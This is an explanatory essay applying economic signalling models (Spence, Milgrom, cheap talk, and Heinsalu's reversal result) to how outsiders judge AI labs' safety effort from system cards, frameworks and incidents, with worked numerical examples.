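# Costly signals of AI safety effort: whether a lab with higher safety costs can signal more, and how disclosures change meaning

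## What a costly signal is, and what safety disclosures are meant to show

In economics, a costly signal is a costly action by a person or company that gives others evidence of something they cannot observe directly. The textbook example is a degree. An employer cannot see how able an applicant is but can see a degree, which is some evidence of ability if able people earn degrees more easily. Outsiders could apply the same reasoning to judge which labs, the companies that build advanced AI systems, are careful.

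Customers, regulators and the public cannot see how much effort a lab puts into safety, and many of its own staff see only part of it, so they judge by what the lab publishes and by what goes wrong. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank, ranks labs on safety twice a year. *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (AFP, 2026) reports that Anthropic scored highest in July 2026, though the institute found that the industry as a whole fell short. For that edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on areas including transparency, safety frameworks and governance, according to Krishan (2026) in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*. A blog post, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), used a cruder method, trying to estimate the safety share of labs' research by counting their publications. In the forum copy of the post, the author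 warned that the count might be accurate and still have only a dubious connection to the thing of interest.

Labs publish four main kinds of safety disclosure, or document about their safety work. A model report, or system card, accompanies a new model and describes the developer's tests and their results. A safety framework sets out in advance which dangerous capabilities the developer will look for and what it will do if it finds them. A risk report presents the developer's case for how much danger its models pose at a given date. An incident report describes something that has already gone wrong. An incident, as distinct from the report, is a public event, such as a scandal or a safety failure, that safety effort makes rarer.

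Safety disclosures are only evidence of a lab's effort. What an outsider should conclude from them depends on which labs would have found it worthwhile to disclose.

### Spence's model

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes an employer who must set a wage before finding out how productive a worker is. Workers know their own ability and can buy education, which takes money, time and effort. In the paper's worked example, education does not make workers more productive, but each unit costs the more productive workers half as much as it costs the others. The employer pays more to people who seem productive, so workers weigh the higher wage against the cost of education. They need not think of themselves as signalling.

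Here a lab takes the worker's place as the sender, and the people who judge it are the receivers. The lab's type is private and lasting, and it is defined by whether the lab's cost of safety effort is low or high. The receivers' belief is the probability they give to the lab being the low-cost type. A higher belief brings the lab something it wants, such as contracts, recruits or lighter regulation.

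Suppose a lab gains 1 if receivers are sure it is low-cost. A unit of effort costs the low-cost lab 1 and the high-cost lab 2. Assume for now that receivers see effort perfectly. They take any lab that reaches a required level of effort to be low-cost and any other lab to be high-cost. No lab gains from stopping partway or exceeding the required level, so each lab either makes exactly that effort or makes none and gets 0.

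| Required effort | Low-cost lab's net gain | High-cost lab's net gain | Who makes the effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | Both |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.5 | Only the low-cost lab |
| 1.2 | −0.2 | −1.4 | Neither |

If the required level is 0.4, the high-cost lab meets it too, so the receivers' belief turns out to be wrong and the arrangement cannot last. If it is 1.2, neither lab meets it. Any level between 0.5 and 1 separates the two labs, so their behaviour reveals their type. Spence's general rule is that the required level must lie between 1 divided by the high-cost type's unit cost and 1 divided by the low-cost type's.

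The middle row is an equilibrium, meaning that each type's effort is its best choice given what receivers believe, and those beliefs follow from what each type does by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence). It is one of infinitely many. A requirement of 0.55 sorts the labs just as well as one of 0.95, but the stricter test uses up nearly everything the low-cost lab gains by passing. The low-cost lab may be better off without the test. If half of all labs are low-cost and nobody signals, each lab gets a belief of 0.5 at no cost, whereas separation always leaves the low-cost lab with less than 0.5 after its costs. Spence could call the extra education a waste because in the model it made nobody more productive. Safety work presumably does make systems safer, so that conclusion doesn't apply to it, but receivers can still draw inferences from it in the same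 way.

Separation is not guaranteed either. Suppose 60% of labs are low-cost. Receivers assume that any lab making less than 0.25 units of effort is high-cost, and draw no conclusion about a lab that makes 0.25 or more. Making 0.25 units of effort costs the high-cost lab 0.5, but receivers then put a 0.6 probability on its being low-cost, so it does better than it would by making no effort. The low-cost lab gets the same benefit at half the cost. Both types therefore make the same effort, and receivers learn nothing about which is which, an outcome economists call pooling. Spence pointed out that job requirements of this sort can persist indefinitely while conveying no information. An industry in which every developer publishes a system card because the lack of one would look terrible could be in this state. There is also a pooling equilibrium in which no lab makes any effort.

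Labs are also harder to tell apart when they can choose only a few levels of effort. If the only levels were 0.4 and 1.2, no test could distinguish them, however different their costs. This matters for disclosures that are close to yes-or-no, such as whether a lab has published a safety framework.

### Why effort should fall as cost rises

This depends on what Spence called a critical assumption, that signalling costs less for senders with more of the hidden quality. If it cost both types the same, both would respond to the reward in the same way. The modern version, called single crossing, is that extra effort always costs the high-cost type more than the low-cost type. The name comes from a graph on which each curve shows the combinations of effort and belief that leave one type equally well off. The high-cost type's curves are steeper everywhere, because it needs a larger increase in belief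 to make up for each unit of effort, so a curve for one type crosses a curve for the other at most once.

From single crossing it takes two lines of algebra to get the standard prediction. Let L be the effort the low-cost lab chooses, H the effort the high-cost lab chooses, and R(L) and R(H) the rewards those efforts bring. With unit costs of 1 and 2, and each lab preferring its own choice to the other's:

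- R(L) − L ≥ R(H) − H
- R(H) − 2H ≥ R(L) − 2L

Adding the two inequalities cancels the rewards and leaves L ≥ H. The high-cost lab may match the low-cost lab's effort, as it does under pooling, but never exceeds it. This holds in any equilibrium, provided both labs face the same reward for the same effort.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) observes that this pattern drives the signalling models of its time. In those models, more talented workers buy more education, and lower-cost firms set lower prices to deter competitors. The known exceptions add something to Spence's set-up. In countersignalling, for example, the best senders skip a signal that middling ones use.

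### Talk and evidence

Much of what labs publish is not a costly signal in this sense, and some of it is just talk. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) defines cheap talk as talk that does not directly affect anyone's payoff, and argues that it can still be informative. In its first example, a firm has a demanding job and an undemanding one to fill, and the applicant, Sally, would be miserable in the wrong one. The firm believes what she says about her ability because she has no reason to lie. In a second version, the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability. She would then claim high ability either way, so the firm learns nothing about her ability unless she does something costly.

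A lab that announces how seriously it takes safety looks much more like the second Sally, because it wants customers to think it careful whether or not it is. Farrell and Rabin also allow for cases in between, where the speaker wants to exaggerate only a little and vague claims can still carry some meaning. A lab may be in that position with some of its audience if overstating its safeguards would hurt it, for example by leading it to take on a contract it could not safely fulfil.

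Evidence that outsiders can check works differently again. Milgrom imagined a salesman with several pieces of data about a product, who may report or conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. If reporting is free and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the buyer assumes the worst about whatever is missing, so the salesman does best to reveal everything. To see why, suppose ten labs each got a different safety test score from 1 to 10, and receivers credit a silent lab with the average, 5.5. Every lab with a 6 or better publishes. The average among the silent labs drops to 3, so the labs with 4 and 5 publish too, and this continues until only the lab with the lowest score has nothing to gain by publishing. A lab's safety costs don't affect this reasoning, so a high-cost lab with a good result would publish as readily as a low-cost one.

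The condition about holding back is often not met for system cards, because readers cannot tell which tests the lab ran and left out. Even when readers could infer bad news from silence, they may not. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports experiments in which senders withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

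A single system card may contain all three: a promise (talk), a test result that an outside team could reproduce (evidence), and signs of months of expensive work (a costly signal). Whether a system card is credible therefore depends on which part is being judged.

### What noise adds

The discussion so far has assumed that receivers see effort itself, but they rarely see a lab's safety effort. The results they see also depend on luck, so a careful lab can have a bad year and a careless one a good year. *Signaling in Deterministic and Stochastic Settings* (Jeitschko and Normann, 2011) gives the similar example of an able student who has a bad day in an exam. *Equilibrium Limit Pricing* (Mirman and Matthews, 1983) was the first paper to build this kind of randomness into a signalling model. In its model, an established firm acts first, and then random swings in demand help to set the price.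 A would-be competitor sees only the price, from which it gets only statistical information about what the established firm knows about the industry.

In Spence's separating equilibrium, a single signal reveals the sender's type. When signals are noisy, as Jeitschko and Normann explain, receivers update their beliefs in steps. Suppose, for illustration, that receivers start with a 0.5 probability that a lab is low-cost, and that a low-cost lab has a 10% chance of an incident in a given year while a high-cost lab, which makes less effort, has a 30% chance. An incident lowers the probability to 0.25, and a year without one raises it to about 0.56. One low-cost lab in ten will have an incident that year and look worse than it is.

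Noise also often reduces Spence's many equilibria to a single separating one. In the noisy models, each type's effort depends on what receivers believed beforehand, whereas the window from 0.5 to 1 in the example above is the same whether low-cost labs are common or rare.

Luck alone does not change the prediction about who works harder. Let R be the average reward for a given effort, allowing for luck. If effort is made only once and luck affects both types alike, they still face the same R, so the rewards still cancel and L is still at least as large as H. *Good signals gone bad* (Heinsalu, 2017) reports that earlier work on pure signalling had not found that noise, repetition, or the two combined reversed this order. The paper's own model does produce a reversal, in which the high-cost sender works harder for a time, because when effort is repeated, the future after an incident is no longer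 worth the same to both types.

### Two meanings of "signal more"

"Can a lab with higher safety costs signal more?" could mean either that the lab makes more effort or that it wins more belief. In Spence's separating equilibrium the two go together, since the lab that makes more effort is the one that receivers believe. Elsewhere, a lab can easily do one without the other. Labs that pool at 0.25 all make an effort, but none of them gains any belief over the others by doing so. A careless lab can also gain belief from a lucky year, without any effort to earn it.

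The answer is mostly settled for receivers' beliefs. Receivers who understand how each type behaves will learn in the right direction on average, a property of Bayes' rule that Heinsalu also relies on. In the incident example, the belief that a lab is low-cost can be expected to end the year at about 0.53 for the low-cost lab and 0.47 for the high-cost lab. Luck will vary between individual labs, but a high-cost lab cannot expect to come out ahead of a low-cost one that started from the same belief unless receivers are wrong about how each type behaves. The answer is open for effort, because Bayes' rule does not limit which type works harder. A high-cost lab could do more safety work than its rival and get no credit for being low-cost, or even lose some.

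A high-cost lab is one for which each unit of safety effort costs more, regardless of how much it spends in total. A rich lab with a huge safety budget may well be low-cost. Cost here includes more than money; Spence counted time and psychic strain. It could be higher if the lab has few people who know how to test for dangerous behaviour and would have to pull them off other work. It could also be higher if the lab's system is harder to make safe, so that the same improvement takes more attempts. Commercial pressure could raise it too, because a month of extra testing costs more when a competitor is about to release.

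A lab's safety costs may be high because it lacks expertise, has a difficult system, or faces commercial pressure, and these causes matter to receivers for different reasons. Spence noted that the cost of a signal may be correlated with one hidden quality and not with another, so receivers who learn that a lab has high costs have not learned why. A lab that lacks expertise may also be cutting corners where nobody can check. A lab with a difficult system may be diligent and still have the more dangerous product. Commercial pressure can rise or fall within a year, so of the three it fits least well with a type that is supposed to last.

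## A model in which the high-cost sender works harder

Heinsalu keeps the basic elements of Spence's model, but has the sender choose effort repeatedly while receivers keep revising their belief. The main model also includes noise and takes some technical work to solve. The preprint, but not the journal version, includes a small example without noise that a reader can check entirely by hand.

### An example without noise

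Suppose that half of all labs are low-cost and half are high-cost. A unit of effort costs a low-cost lab 1 and a high-cost lab 2. Each year a lab chooses its effort, and receivers see it. The lab then gets a reward equal to the probability receivers assign to its being low-cost, minus the cost of its effort. The discount factor is 0.9, so a reward next year is worth 0.9 times the same reward now. A reward of 1 every year forever, starting this year, is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10.

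In the equilibrium Heinsalu constructs, every high-cost lab makes an effort of 1/2 in the first year. A low-cost lab does so with probability 1/3 and otherwise makes no effort. If 600 labs are split evenly between the two types, 300 high-cost labs and 100 low-cost labs make the effort. Receivers who see a lab make the effort therefore lower their belief that it is low-cost from 0.5 to 0.25. Only low-cost labs ever make no effort, so seeing no effort raises that belief to 1.

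A lab that worked in the first year can stop, because the belief stays at 0.25 whatever it does afterwards. A lab that idled has to exert an effort of 8/9 in every later year to keep its new reputation. If it falls short once, the belief drops to 0 and never recovers.

| | Works in the first year | Idles in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| High-cost lab | 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 | 1 + 0 = 1.0 |
| Low-cost lab | 2.5 − 0.5 = 2.0 | 1 + 9 × (1 − 8/9) = 2.0 |

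The high-cost lab does better by working than by idling. Working costs 1 and secures a reward of 0.25 a year for ever, which is worth 2.5. Idling brings one excellent year, but keeping up the reputation after that would cost about 1.78 a year for a reward of 1, so the lab gives it up and gets nothing more.

Working costs the low-cost lab only 0.5, which leaves it with 2.0. If it idles, it gets 1 in the first year and nets 1/9 in every later year. The later years are together worth 9 times 1/9, or 1, so its total is also 2.0. The two payoffs must be equal because the lab would not be willing to choose at random if it preferred one option.

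The preprint gives the later effort as 9/10, which is slightly too high. The low-cost lab would then net only 0.1 a year and get 1.9 from idling and 2.0 from working, so it would always work in the first year and the pattern would not hold. An effort of 8/9 fixes the example without changing anything for the high-cost lab.

In the first year, the high-cost lab's effort is 1/2 and the low-cost lab's is 1/6 on average. The standard proof that effort falls as cost rises requires the rewards to cancel, and here they don't because idling is worth different amounts to the two labs. Working brings either lab 2.5 before costs. Idling is worth 2.0 to the low-cost lab but only 1.0 to the high-cost lab, because what comes afterwards is too costly for it. Working instead of idling therefore gains the high-cost lab 1.5 before costs and the low-cost lab 0.5. The high-cost lab works harder because its gain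 is three times as large, while its cost of effort is only twice as large.

Some low-cost labs have to work in the first year. If none did, effort would reveal that a lab has high costs, the belief would fall to 0, and high-cost labs would be better off idling.

### Beliefs about things that never happen

Suppose a high-cost lab made an effort of 0.4 in the first year instead of 0.5, which would save it 0.2. No lab does this in equilibrium, so Bayes' rule does not determine what receivers should conclude. Heinsalu assumes that the belief drops to 0 permanently. If receivers treated 0.4 like 0.5, labs would reduce their effort and the equilibrium would no longer hold. The harsh reaction to a later lapse is also an assumption, since labs that made no effort in the first year never lapse in equilibrium. Heinsalu calls such assumptions belief threats.

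Signalling theorists have long faced this difficulty. Zeng (2025) explains in *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* that some of the many equilibria in signalling games seem implausible because of what receivers would believe after an unexpected move. Economists have proposed rules, called refinements, for deciding which of these beliefs are reasonable. Under one of the most widely used, the intuitive criterion, receivers attribute an unexpected move only to types of sender that could conceivably gain from it.

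Refinements are disputed. Zeng uses a version of Spence's model in which workers are worth either 1 or 2 to a firm, and each unit of education costs the better workers 0.5 and the weaker workers 1. The intuitive criterion selects the equilibrium in which the better workers each buy one unit of education, leaving them with 1.5 while the weaker workers get 1. It selects this equilibrium no matter how rare the weaker workers are. If they make up 1% of workers, a firm that ignored education could pay everyone 1.99, and all the workers would be better off. The economist Joseph Stiglitz objected that the criterion changes what receivers believe about unexpected moves but holds fixed what they believe about expected ones, even though the two sets of beliefs should be consistent.

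A sceptic could therefore object that the result in the noiseless example depends on conveniently chosen beliefs, and no agreed refinement would settle the matter. Heinsalu anticipated this objection and uses noise in the main model to address it.

### The model with noise

In the main model, time runs continuously and the sender chooses an effort e between 0 and 1 at every moment. Receivers never see the effort. They see only incidents, which arrive at random at the rate

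λ(1 − e) + d

Here λ (lambda) is the rate of incidents that effort can prevent, and d is the rate of those it cannot. If λ is 2 a year and d is 0.5, a sender who makes no effort has 2.5 incidents a year on average, and one who makes full effort has 0.5.

Heinsalu illustrates the model with a politician who may be benevolent or selfish. Effort means obeying the law to the letter, including paying every tax and refusing every bribe, and an incident is a scandal. Obeying the law costs the selfish politician more, because the benevolent one would feel some distress at being dishonest. Voters care about the politician's decisions on important matters, which they cannot observe and which the benevolent politician makes in the public interest. They do not care about the politician's taxes as such, and scandals matter to them only as evidence of the politician's type.

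At each moment, the politician gets a reward that rises with the voters' belief that the politician is benevolent, because an election might come at any time. The politician discounts future rewards at a rate r.

Heinsalu also assumes what the paper calls strong single crossing. Ordinary single crossing compares the two types' costs at the same level of effort. Under the strong version, the low-cost type's most costly unit of effort still costs less than the high-cost type's least costly unit. This makes the reversal harder to get, because the high-cost type must work when every unit of effort would cost the other type less.

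Each type's effort depends only on the current belief, not on the date or how the belief got there. Economists call such a strategy Markov and stationary. This restriction rules out elaborate punishments based on past events, which could also produce strange behaviour. The sender could not gain by departing from it. If receivers expect effort to depend only on the belief, the sender faces the same future whenever the belief returns to a given level, so the same effort is a best choice each time.

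### How belief moves

Because receivers cannot see effort, they interpret events in the light of the effort they expect from each type. Let L be the effort they expect from the low-cost type and H the effort they expect from the high-cost type. The rule is simplest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the belief divided by one minus the belief:

- Between incidents, the log-odds drift at the rate λ(L − H).
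- At an incident, the log-odds jump by ln[(λ(1 − L) + d) / (λ(1 − H) + d)].

The fraction in the second line is just the low-cost type's expected rate of incidents divided by the high-cost type's. (Later passages of both versions omit the logarithm from this formula, but the derivation needs it.)

Take λ = 2 and d = 0.5 again, and suppose that receivers expect no effort from the low-cost type and an effort of 0.5 from the high-cost type. They then expect 2.5 incidents a year from the low-cost type and 1.5 from the high-cost type. An incident multiplies the odds that the sender is the low-cost type by 2.5/1.5, so a belief of 0.5 rises to about 0.63. Three months without an incident lower it to about 0.44. An incident improves the sender's reputation here because receivers expect more incidents from the low-cost type.

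If receivers expect equal effort from both types, the drift and the jump are both zero, so their belief doesn't change whatever happens. Effort can't improve the sender's reputation, so neither type makes any. This rules out an equilibrium in which both types make the same positive effort, which was possible when receivers could see effort directly. It also means there is always an equilibrium in which neither type makes any effort at any belief.

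### When effort is worth making

A sender who slacks off unnoticed does not change the belief directly. Effort matters only because it makes incidents rarer. Call the discounted total of a sender's future rewards, less future costs, the sender's value at a given belief. One more unit of effort prevents incidents at the rate λ, and each incident prevented saves the difference between the value before it and the value after it. So the sender compares

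λ × (value before an incident − value after it)

with the marginal cost of effort. If the benefit is below the cost of even the first bit of effort, the sender makes none. If it exceeds the cost of the last bit, the sender makes full effort. In between, effort settles where the two are equal.

Suppose unit costs are 1 and 2 as before, and λ is 2. The high-cost sender will work only if an incident would lower its value by at least 1, and the low-cost sender will idle only if an incident would lower its value by 0.5 or less. So the high-cost sender will work while the low-cost sender idles only if the high-cost sender would lose at least twice as much value from an incident. Receivers treat the two identically, so the difference has to come from what each type can do after an incident.

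It also has to come from an incident that improves the sender's reputation, because when only the high-cost type works, an incident makes receivers think the sender is more likely to be the low-cost type, as in the calculation above. It therefore makes sense for the high-cost sender to work to prevent incidents only if a better reputation leaves it worse off.

### The four phases

Heinsalu shows how this can happen by tracing a politician's career through four phases. Each corresponds to a range of beliefs.

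| Phase | Benevolent politician | Selfish politician | If nothing happens | If a scandal breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early career | No effort | Some effort | Belief falls gradually until the politician becomes an insider | Belief jumps up and scrutiny begins |
| Insider | No effort | No effort | Belief stays the same | Belief stays the same |
| Scrutiny | Full effort | No effort | Belief rises | Belief falls sharply and the politician is tainted |
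| Tainted | No effort | No effort | Belief stays the same | Belief stays the same |

Early in the career, the selfish politician makes an effort to obey the law and the benevolent one does not. Voters know this, so their belief that the politician is benevolent drifts down as long as no scandal breaks. Once that belief reaches a lower threshold, the politician becomes an insider. From then on, voters ignore scandals, neither type makes any effort, and the politician's reputation stays permanently below where it started.

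An early scandal raises the belief that the politician is benevolent and begins the scrutiny phase. In this phase a benevolent politician makes full effort and a selfish one makes none, so a period without scandal becomes evidence of benevolence and the belief keeps rising. A scandal under scrutiny is strong evidence of selfishness, and it permanently leaves the politician with a tainted reputation, which is worse than an insider's.

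The phases do not sort politicians perfectly. A benevolent politician can become an insider by making no effort and happening to avoid a scandal. A selfish politician makes only some effort early on, so an early scandal is still possible. After one, that politician has a better reputation for a while, stops making an effort and usually ends up tainted.

The noiseless example had the same structure. If the lab worked in the first year, the belief became 0.25 permanently, which corresponds to insider status. If it idled, the belief became 1, but the lab had to maintain it every year, as a politician under scrutiny must, and a lapse took it to 0.

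### Why only the high-cost sender avoids scrutiny

Both types get the same reward from a good reputation, but only the benevolent politician can keep it once scrutiny starts. To see how much this matters, suppose the yearly reward equals the belief, the discount rate is 0.1, λ is 2 and d is 0. Suppose also that the politician becomes an insider at a belief of 0.3 and that scrutiny starts at 0.6.

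Insider status is worth 0.3/0.1, or 3, to either type. If full effort costs the benevolent politician 0.2 a year, scrutiny is worth about 7.8 to them, because full effort prevents every scandal and the belief climbs towards 1. The selfish politician makes no effort under scrutiny and has a scandal after six months on average, so even with the highest possible reward until then, scrutiny would be worth only 1/(0.1 + 2), or less than 0.5. The selfish politician therefore has a strong reason to avoid an early scandal, while the benevolent one would gain from it.

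In some of Heinsalu's equilibria, the benevolent politician does lose a little from an early scandal, but not enough to justify the cost of preventing it. Either way, this politician can make up for low effort now by working later. The selfish politician cannot, because working under scrutiny would cost too much. *Reversing famous results in signalling, adverse selection and search* (Heinsalu, 2023) summarises the high-cost sender's motive as "to avoid future information revelation". The original paper compares it to guilty people avoiding an investigation.

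Scrutiny is essential to this. Suppose an early scandal raised the belief to a level at which both types could idle forever. The selfish politician would then gain a permanently better reputation from the scandal without any effort, and would have no reason to work to prevent it. Heinsalu uses this argument to rule out any equilibrium in which the high-cost type works harder over some range of beliefs and both types idle at every higher belief.

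For the same reason, scrutiny must not be too easy to outlast. When d is zero, it has to continue forever. If it ended once the belief was high enough, a selfish politician close to that level would work to reach it. When d is positive, scrutiny ends at some high belief, because an incident then does less damage to a sender's reputation if receivers are already almost certain that the sender is low-cost.

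### The conditions for the reversal

None of this shows yet that the phases fit together. Each type's effort has to be its best choice at every belief, and the jumps in belief have to follow from those efforts. Heinsalu reduces the requirement to five incentive conditions. In the politician's terms, with the loss from a scandal multiplied by λ in each case:

- Under scrutiny, the benevolent politician's smallest loss from a scandal is enough to justify the last bit of effort.
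- Under scrutiny, the selfish politician's largest loss is not enough to justify even the first bit.
- In the early career, the benevolent politician's largest loss from entering scrutiny is not enough to justify the first bit of effort.
- In the early career, the selfish politician's loss is not large enough to justify full effort.
- In the early career, the selfish politician's loss is large enough to justify an effort that makes a scandal lift the belief all the way into the scrutiny range.

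A sixth, technical condition ensures that after a scandal under scrutiny, the belief falls to a level at which both types idle. This keeps the values easy to calculate.

The second and fifth conditions are in tension. The fifth requires the selfish politician to fear a scandal early on, when it would improve the politician's reputation. The second requires the politician not to fear one enough to work under scrutiny, when it would ruin that reputation. Both can hold because a selfish politician under scrutiny has little left to lose. Suppose a tainted reputation is worth nothing and d is zero. Under the second condition, a unit of effort then costs at least λ times what scrutiny is worth to the selfish politician. Under the fifth, the early loss is big enough to cover that cost. Insider status must therefore be worth at least twice as much to the selfish politician as scrutiny is when it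 begins. In the calculation above, it was worth more than six times as much.

The last two conditions keep the selfish politician's early effort within bounds. The more effort voters expect from the selfish politician, the more strongly a scandal points to the benevolent type, and the further the belief jumps. The size of the jump determines how much the selfish politician loses, and therefore how much effort is worth making. Suppose that d is zero, that insider status comes at a belief of 0.4 and that scrutiny starts at 0.6. A scandal that strikes just above 0.4 must multiply the odds by 2.25 to reach scrutiny, which requires voters to expect an effort of at least 5/9 from the selfish politician. Heinsalu uses the two conditions to show that some effort below 1 is consistent with the jump it produces. Both conditions are easier to meet if costs rise steeply as effort approaches its maximum,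 because moderate effort is then worthwhile but full effort is not.

These conditions are sufficient, so an equilibrium of this kind may exist even where one of them fails. Checking them requires first calculating the politician's value at different beliefs. Heinsalu therefore also gives a numerical example and stricter conditions that use only costs, rewards, the discount rate and λ. The stricter conditions hold over a region of parameters, so small changes in costs or rewards need not overturn the result.

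### Why noise makes the result more convincing

The noiseless example relied on what receivers would think if they saw an effort of 0.4. With noise, they never see effort, and both a scandal and a quiet spell can follow from the behaviour they expect. Si and Zhou (2026) make the general point in *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling*, where an applicant's effort produces a noisy test score. Any score can follow from any effort, so no score is unexpected, and the modeller doesn't have to specify beliefs by hand or refine them.

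The change is clearest in the scrutiny phase. In the noiseless example, the low-cost lab kept working because a single lapse would cut the belief from 1 to 0, and Heinsalu assumed that receivers would react this way. In the noisy model with d at zero, a scandal under scrutiny also cuts the belief to 0, but now Bayes' rule requires it. Benevolent politicians make full effort in this phase and have no scandals, so a scandal can only come from a selfish politician, who makes no effort.

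When d is zero, full effort makes incidents impossible. If receivers expected full effort from both types, Bayes' rule would therefore give no belief after an incident, just as it gives none after an effort of 0.4 in the noiseless example. Heinsalu assumes that the belief would stay unchanged, as Bayes' rule would imply if d were slightly above zero. Heinsalu notes that a harsher rule, which treats such an incident as near-proof of high cost, could support equilibria in which both types make full effort. The reversal does not depend on this choice, because receivers do not expect full effort from both types in any of the four phases.

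Noise leaves a single equilibrium in the one-shot game that Jeitschko and Normann studied, but Heinsalu's model can have several. The equilibrium in which nobody makes any effort always exists. If there is one equilibrium in which the high-cost type works harder for a time, there are infinitely many, because slight shifts in the thresholds between phases produce others. The preprint points out that refinements that restrict beliefs about unexpected moves cannot choose among them, because Bayes' rule already determines every belief. Heinsalu has therefore proved that a high-cost sender can work harder than a low-cost one without relying on arbitrary beliefs, but the theory does not predict that it will.

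## How the same incident changes meaning as reputation moves

In Heinsalu's model, an incident is evidence that a lab is the type receivers expect to put less effort into safety, because they expect that type to have more incidents. It therefore raises their belief that the lab is low-cost when they expect high-cost labs to put in more effort, and lowers it when they expect low-cost labs to. Specifically, an incident multiplies the odds that the lab is low-cost by the low-cost type's expected incident rate divided by the high-cost type's.

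If an incident raises receivers' belief, a quiet spell always lowers it, and vice versa. If both raised it, receivers would know the rise was coming and should have raised their belief already.

News is easier to interpret when nobody's behaviour affects how likely it is. In one of Milgrom's models, for example, good news about a firm's prospects always raises its share price. But the likelihood of a safety incident depends on labs' efforts to prevent it, and in Heinsalu's model those efforts depend on what receivers already believe.

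### A worked example

Heinsalu gives a numerical example of the four phases (early career, insider, scrutiny and tainted), mostly as a graph. The results below are new calculations from the paper's equations, rounded, for a lab that starts at a belief of 0.5. The example assumes the following:

- The yearly reward is exp(l)/(exp(l) + exp(4.2)), where l is the natural logarithm of the odds that the lab is low-cost. In terms of the odds themselves, this is odds/(odds + 66.7).
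- A year of full effort costs the low-cost lab 1/10 and the high-cost lab 200/201, or about 0.995.
- The discount rate r is 1/100 a year, so a reward of 1 a year for ever is worth 100.
- λ is 2 and d is 0, so a lab that makes no effort has two incidents a year on average, and a lab that makes full effort has none.

This reward stays very small until receivers are almost certain. It is about 0.01 a year at a belief of 0.4 and 0.015 at 0.5, and it reaches 0.5 only at a belief of 0.985. This might describe a market in which the valuable contracts go only to labs that nearly everyone trusts.

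A lab becomes an insider when belief falls to 0.4 and comes under scrutiny when belief exceeds 0.6. At the starting belief of 0.5, receivers expect no effort from a low-cost lab and effort of about 0.97 from a high-cost lab.

| Phase | Incidents a year expected from a low-cost lab | Incidents a year expected from a high-cost lab | Effect of an incident on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early career, at 0.5 | 2 | 0.05 | Multiplies them by about 39 |
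| Insider, at 0.4 | 2 | 2 | None |
| Scrutiny, above 0.6 | 0 | 2 | Cuts them to zero |

An incident when belief is at 0.5 therefore raises it to about 0.975. Without an incident, belief falls to 0.46 after a month and to 0.4 after about two and a half months. It falls even though the lab has done nothing visibly wrong, because almost every high-cost lab also has a clean record. Once belief reaches 0.4, it stays there permanently, because receivers expect the same behaviour from both types of insider.

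A low-cost lab has about a 34% chance of an incident before it becomes an insider, and a high-cost lab has about a 0.4% chance. Out of 1,000 labs of each type, 336 low-cost labs and 4 high-cost labs have an incident, which leaves 664 low-cost and 996 high-cost labs with clean records. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a lab with a clean record is low-cost is 664/(664 + 996), or 0.40, which matches the belief receivers arrive at. Of the 340 labs that have an incident, about 99% are low-cost.

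### What scrutiny is worth to each type

The high-cost lab puts effort into safety early on to avoid scrutiny. The table quantifies this motive for the example by showing what each position is worth to each type of lab after costs.

| Position | Value to the low-cost lab | Value to the high-cost lab |
|---|---|---|
| Insider status | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Entering scrutiny at a belief of 0.6 | 88 | 0.04 |
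| Entering scrutiny at a belief of 0.975 | 89.5 | 0.29 |

Under scrutiny, the low-cost lab's reward rises close to 1 a year within a few years. A steady reward of 1 a year would be worth 100. Permanent full effort reduces that by 10, and the wait for belief to rise reduces it by about 2 more if the lab enters with belief at 0.6. The high-cost lab usually has another incident before its reward becomes large, so it prefers the insider's 0.01 a year for ever.

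The low-cost lab's prospects at a belief of 0.5 are worth about 31, since it has a one-in-three chance of reaching scrutiny. An incident would raise their value to 89.5, so the lab would welcome one, although it cannot cause one in the model.

For the high-cost lab, a reputation of 0.5 is worth about 0.79, which is the 0.99 from insider status minus roughly 0.20 for the effort of getting there. An incident would reduce this to 0.29, a loss of about 0.5. Full effort prevents an average of two incidents a year, so it saves the lab about 0.995 a year, the same amount that the effort costs.

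The lab is therefore indifferent between working and idling, so it is willing to choose an effort of 0.97. The equilibrium requires this level because the effort receivers expect affects how much the lab loses from an incident. If they expected less effort from the high-cost lab, an incident would raise their belief by less and leave the lab in a worse position under scrutiny. Its loss would then exceed the cost of preventing an incident, so it would want to make full effort. If they expected more, their belief would rise by more, the loss would be smaller than the cost of prevention, and the lab would want to make no effort.

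The same reasoning explains why effort rises as belief falls. A high-cost lab close to insider status needs little more effort to reach it, so its current position is worth more. For the lab to remain indifferent, an incident must also put it in a better position, which requires a larger jump in belief. Receivers must therefore expect more effort from the high-cost lab. At a belief of 0.45, effort is about 0.993 and an incident raises belief to 0.991. Just above 0.4, effort is about 0.9998 and an incident would make receivers almost certain that the lab was low-cost.

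Some of this is hard to take literally. An incident leaves the odds unchanged at 0.4 but multiplies them by several thousand just above it. An indifferent lab also has no reason to pick the effort that the equilibrium needs, though it would have one if each extra unit of effort cost more than the last.

The high-cost lab's unit cost is also the lowest the example allows. Once receivers are nearly certain that the lab is low-cost, effort under scrutiny would save it 2/2.01 a year, which is exactly 200/201. If its costs were any lower, it would start making an effort under scrutiny when belief got high enough, and the equilibrium would no longer hold. The pattern still holds if the cost is somewhat higher. At a unit cost of 1.1, for example, an incident at 0.5 raises belief to about 0.95.

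### The second incident

Suppose a high-cost lab has an incident when belief is at 0.5, despite its efforts. Belief jumps to 0.975, and the lab's reward rises from 0.015 to about 0.37 a year. The lab now stops making an effort, whereas a low-cost lab in the same position would start.

Time without an incident therefore raises belief in the lab, from 0.975 to above 0.996 over a year. A second incident reduces that belief to 0, and the lab permanently loses its reward.

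The two incidents could be identical and only months apart, yet the first multiplied the odds by 39 and the second reduced them to zero. The rules, the rewards, and the lab's type and costs all stayed the same. The results differed because belief about the lab changed between the incidents, and both types of lab respond to that belief.

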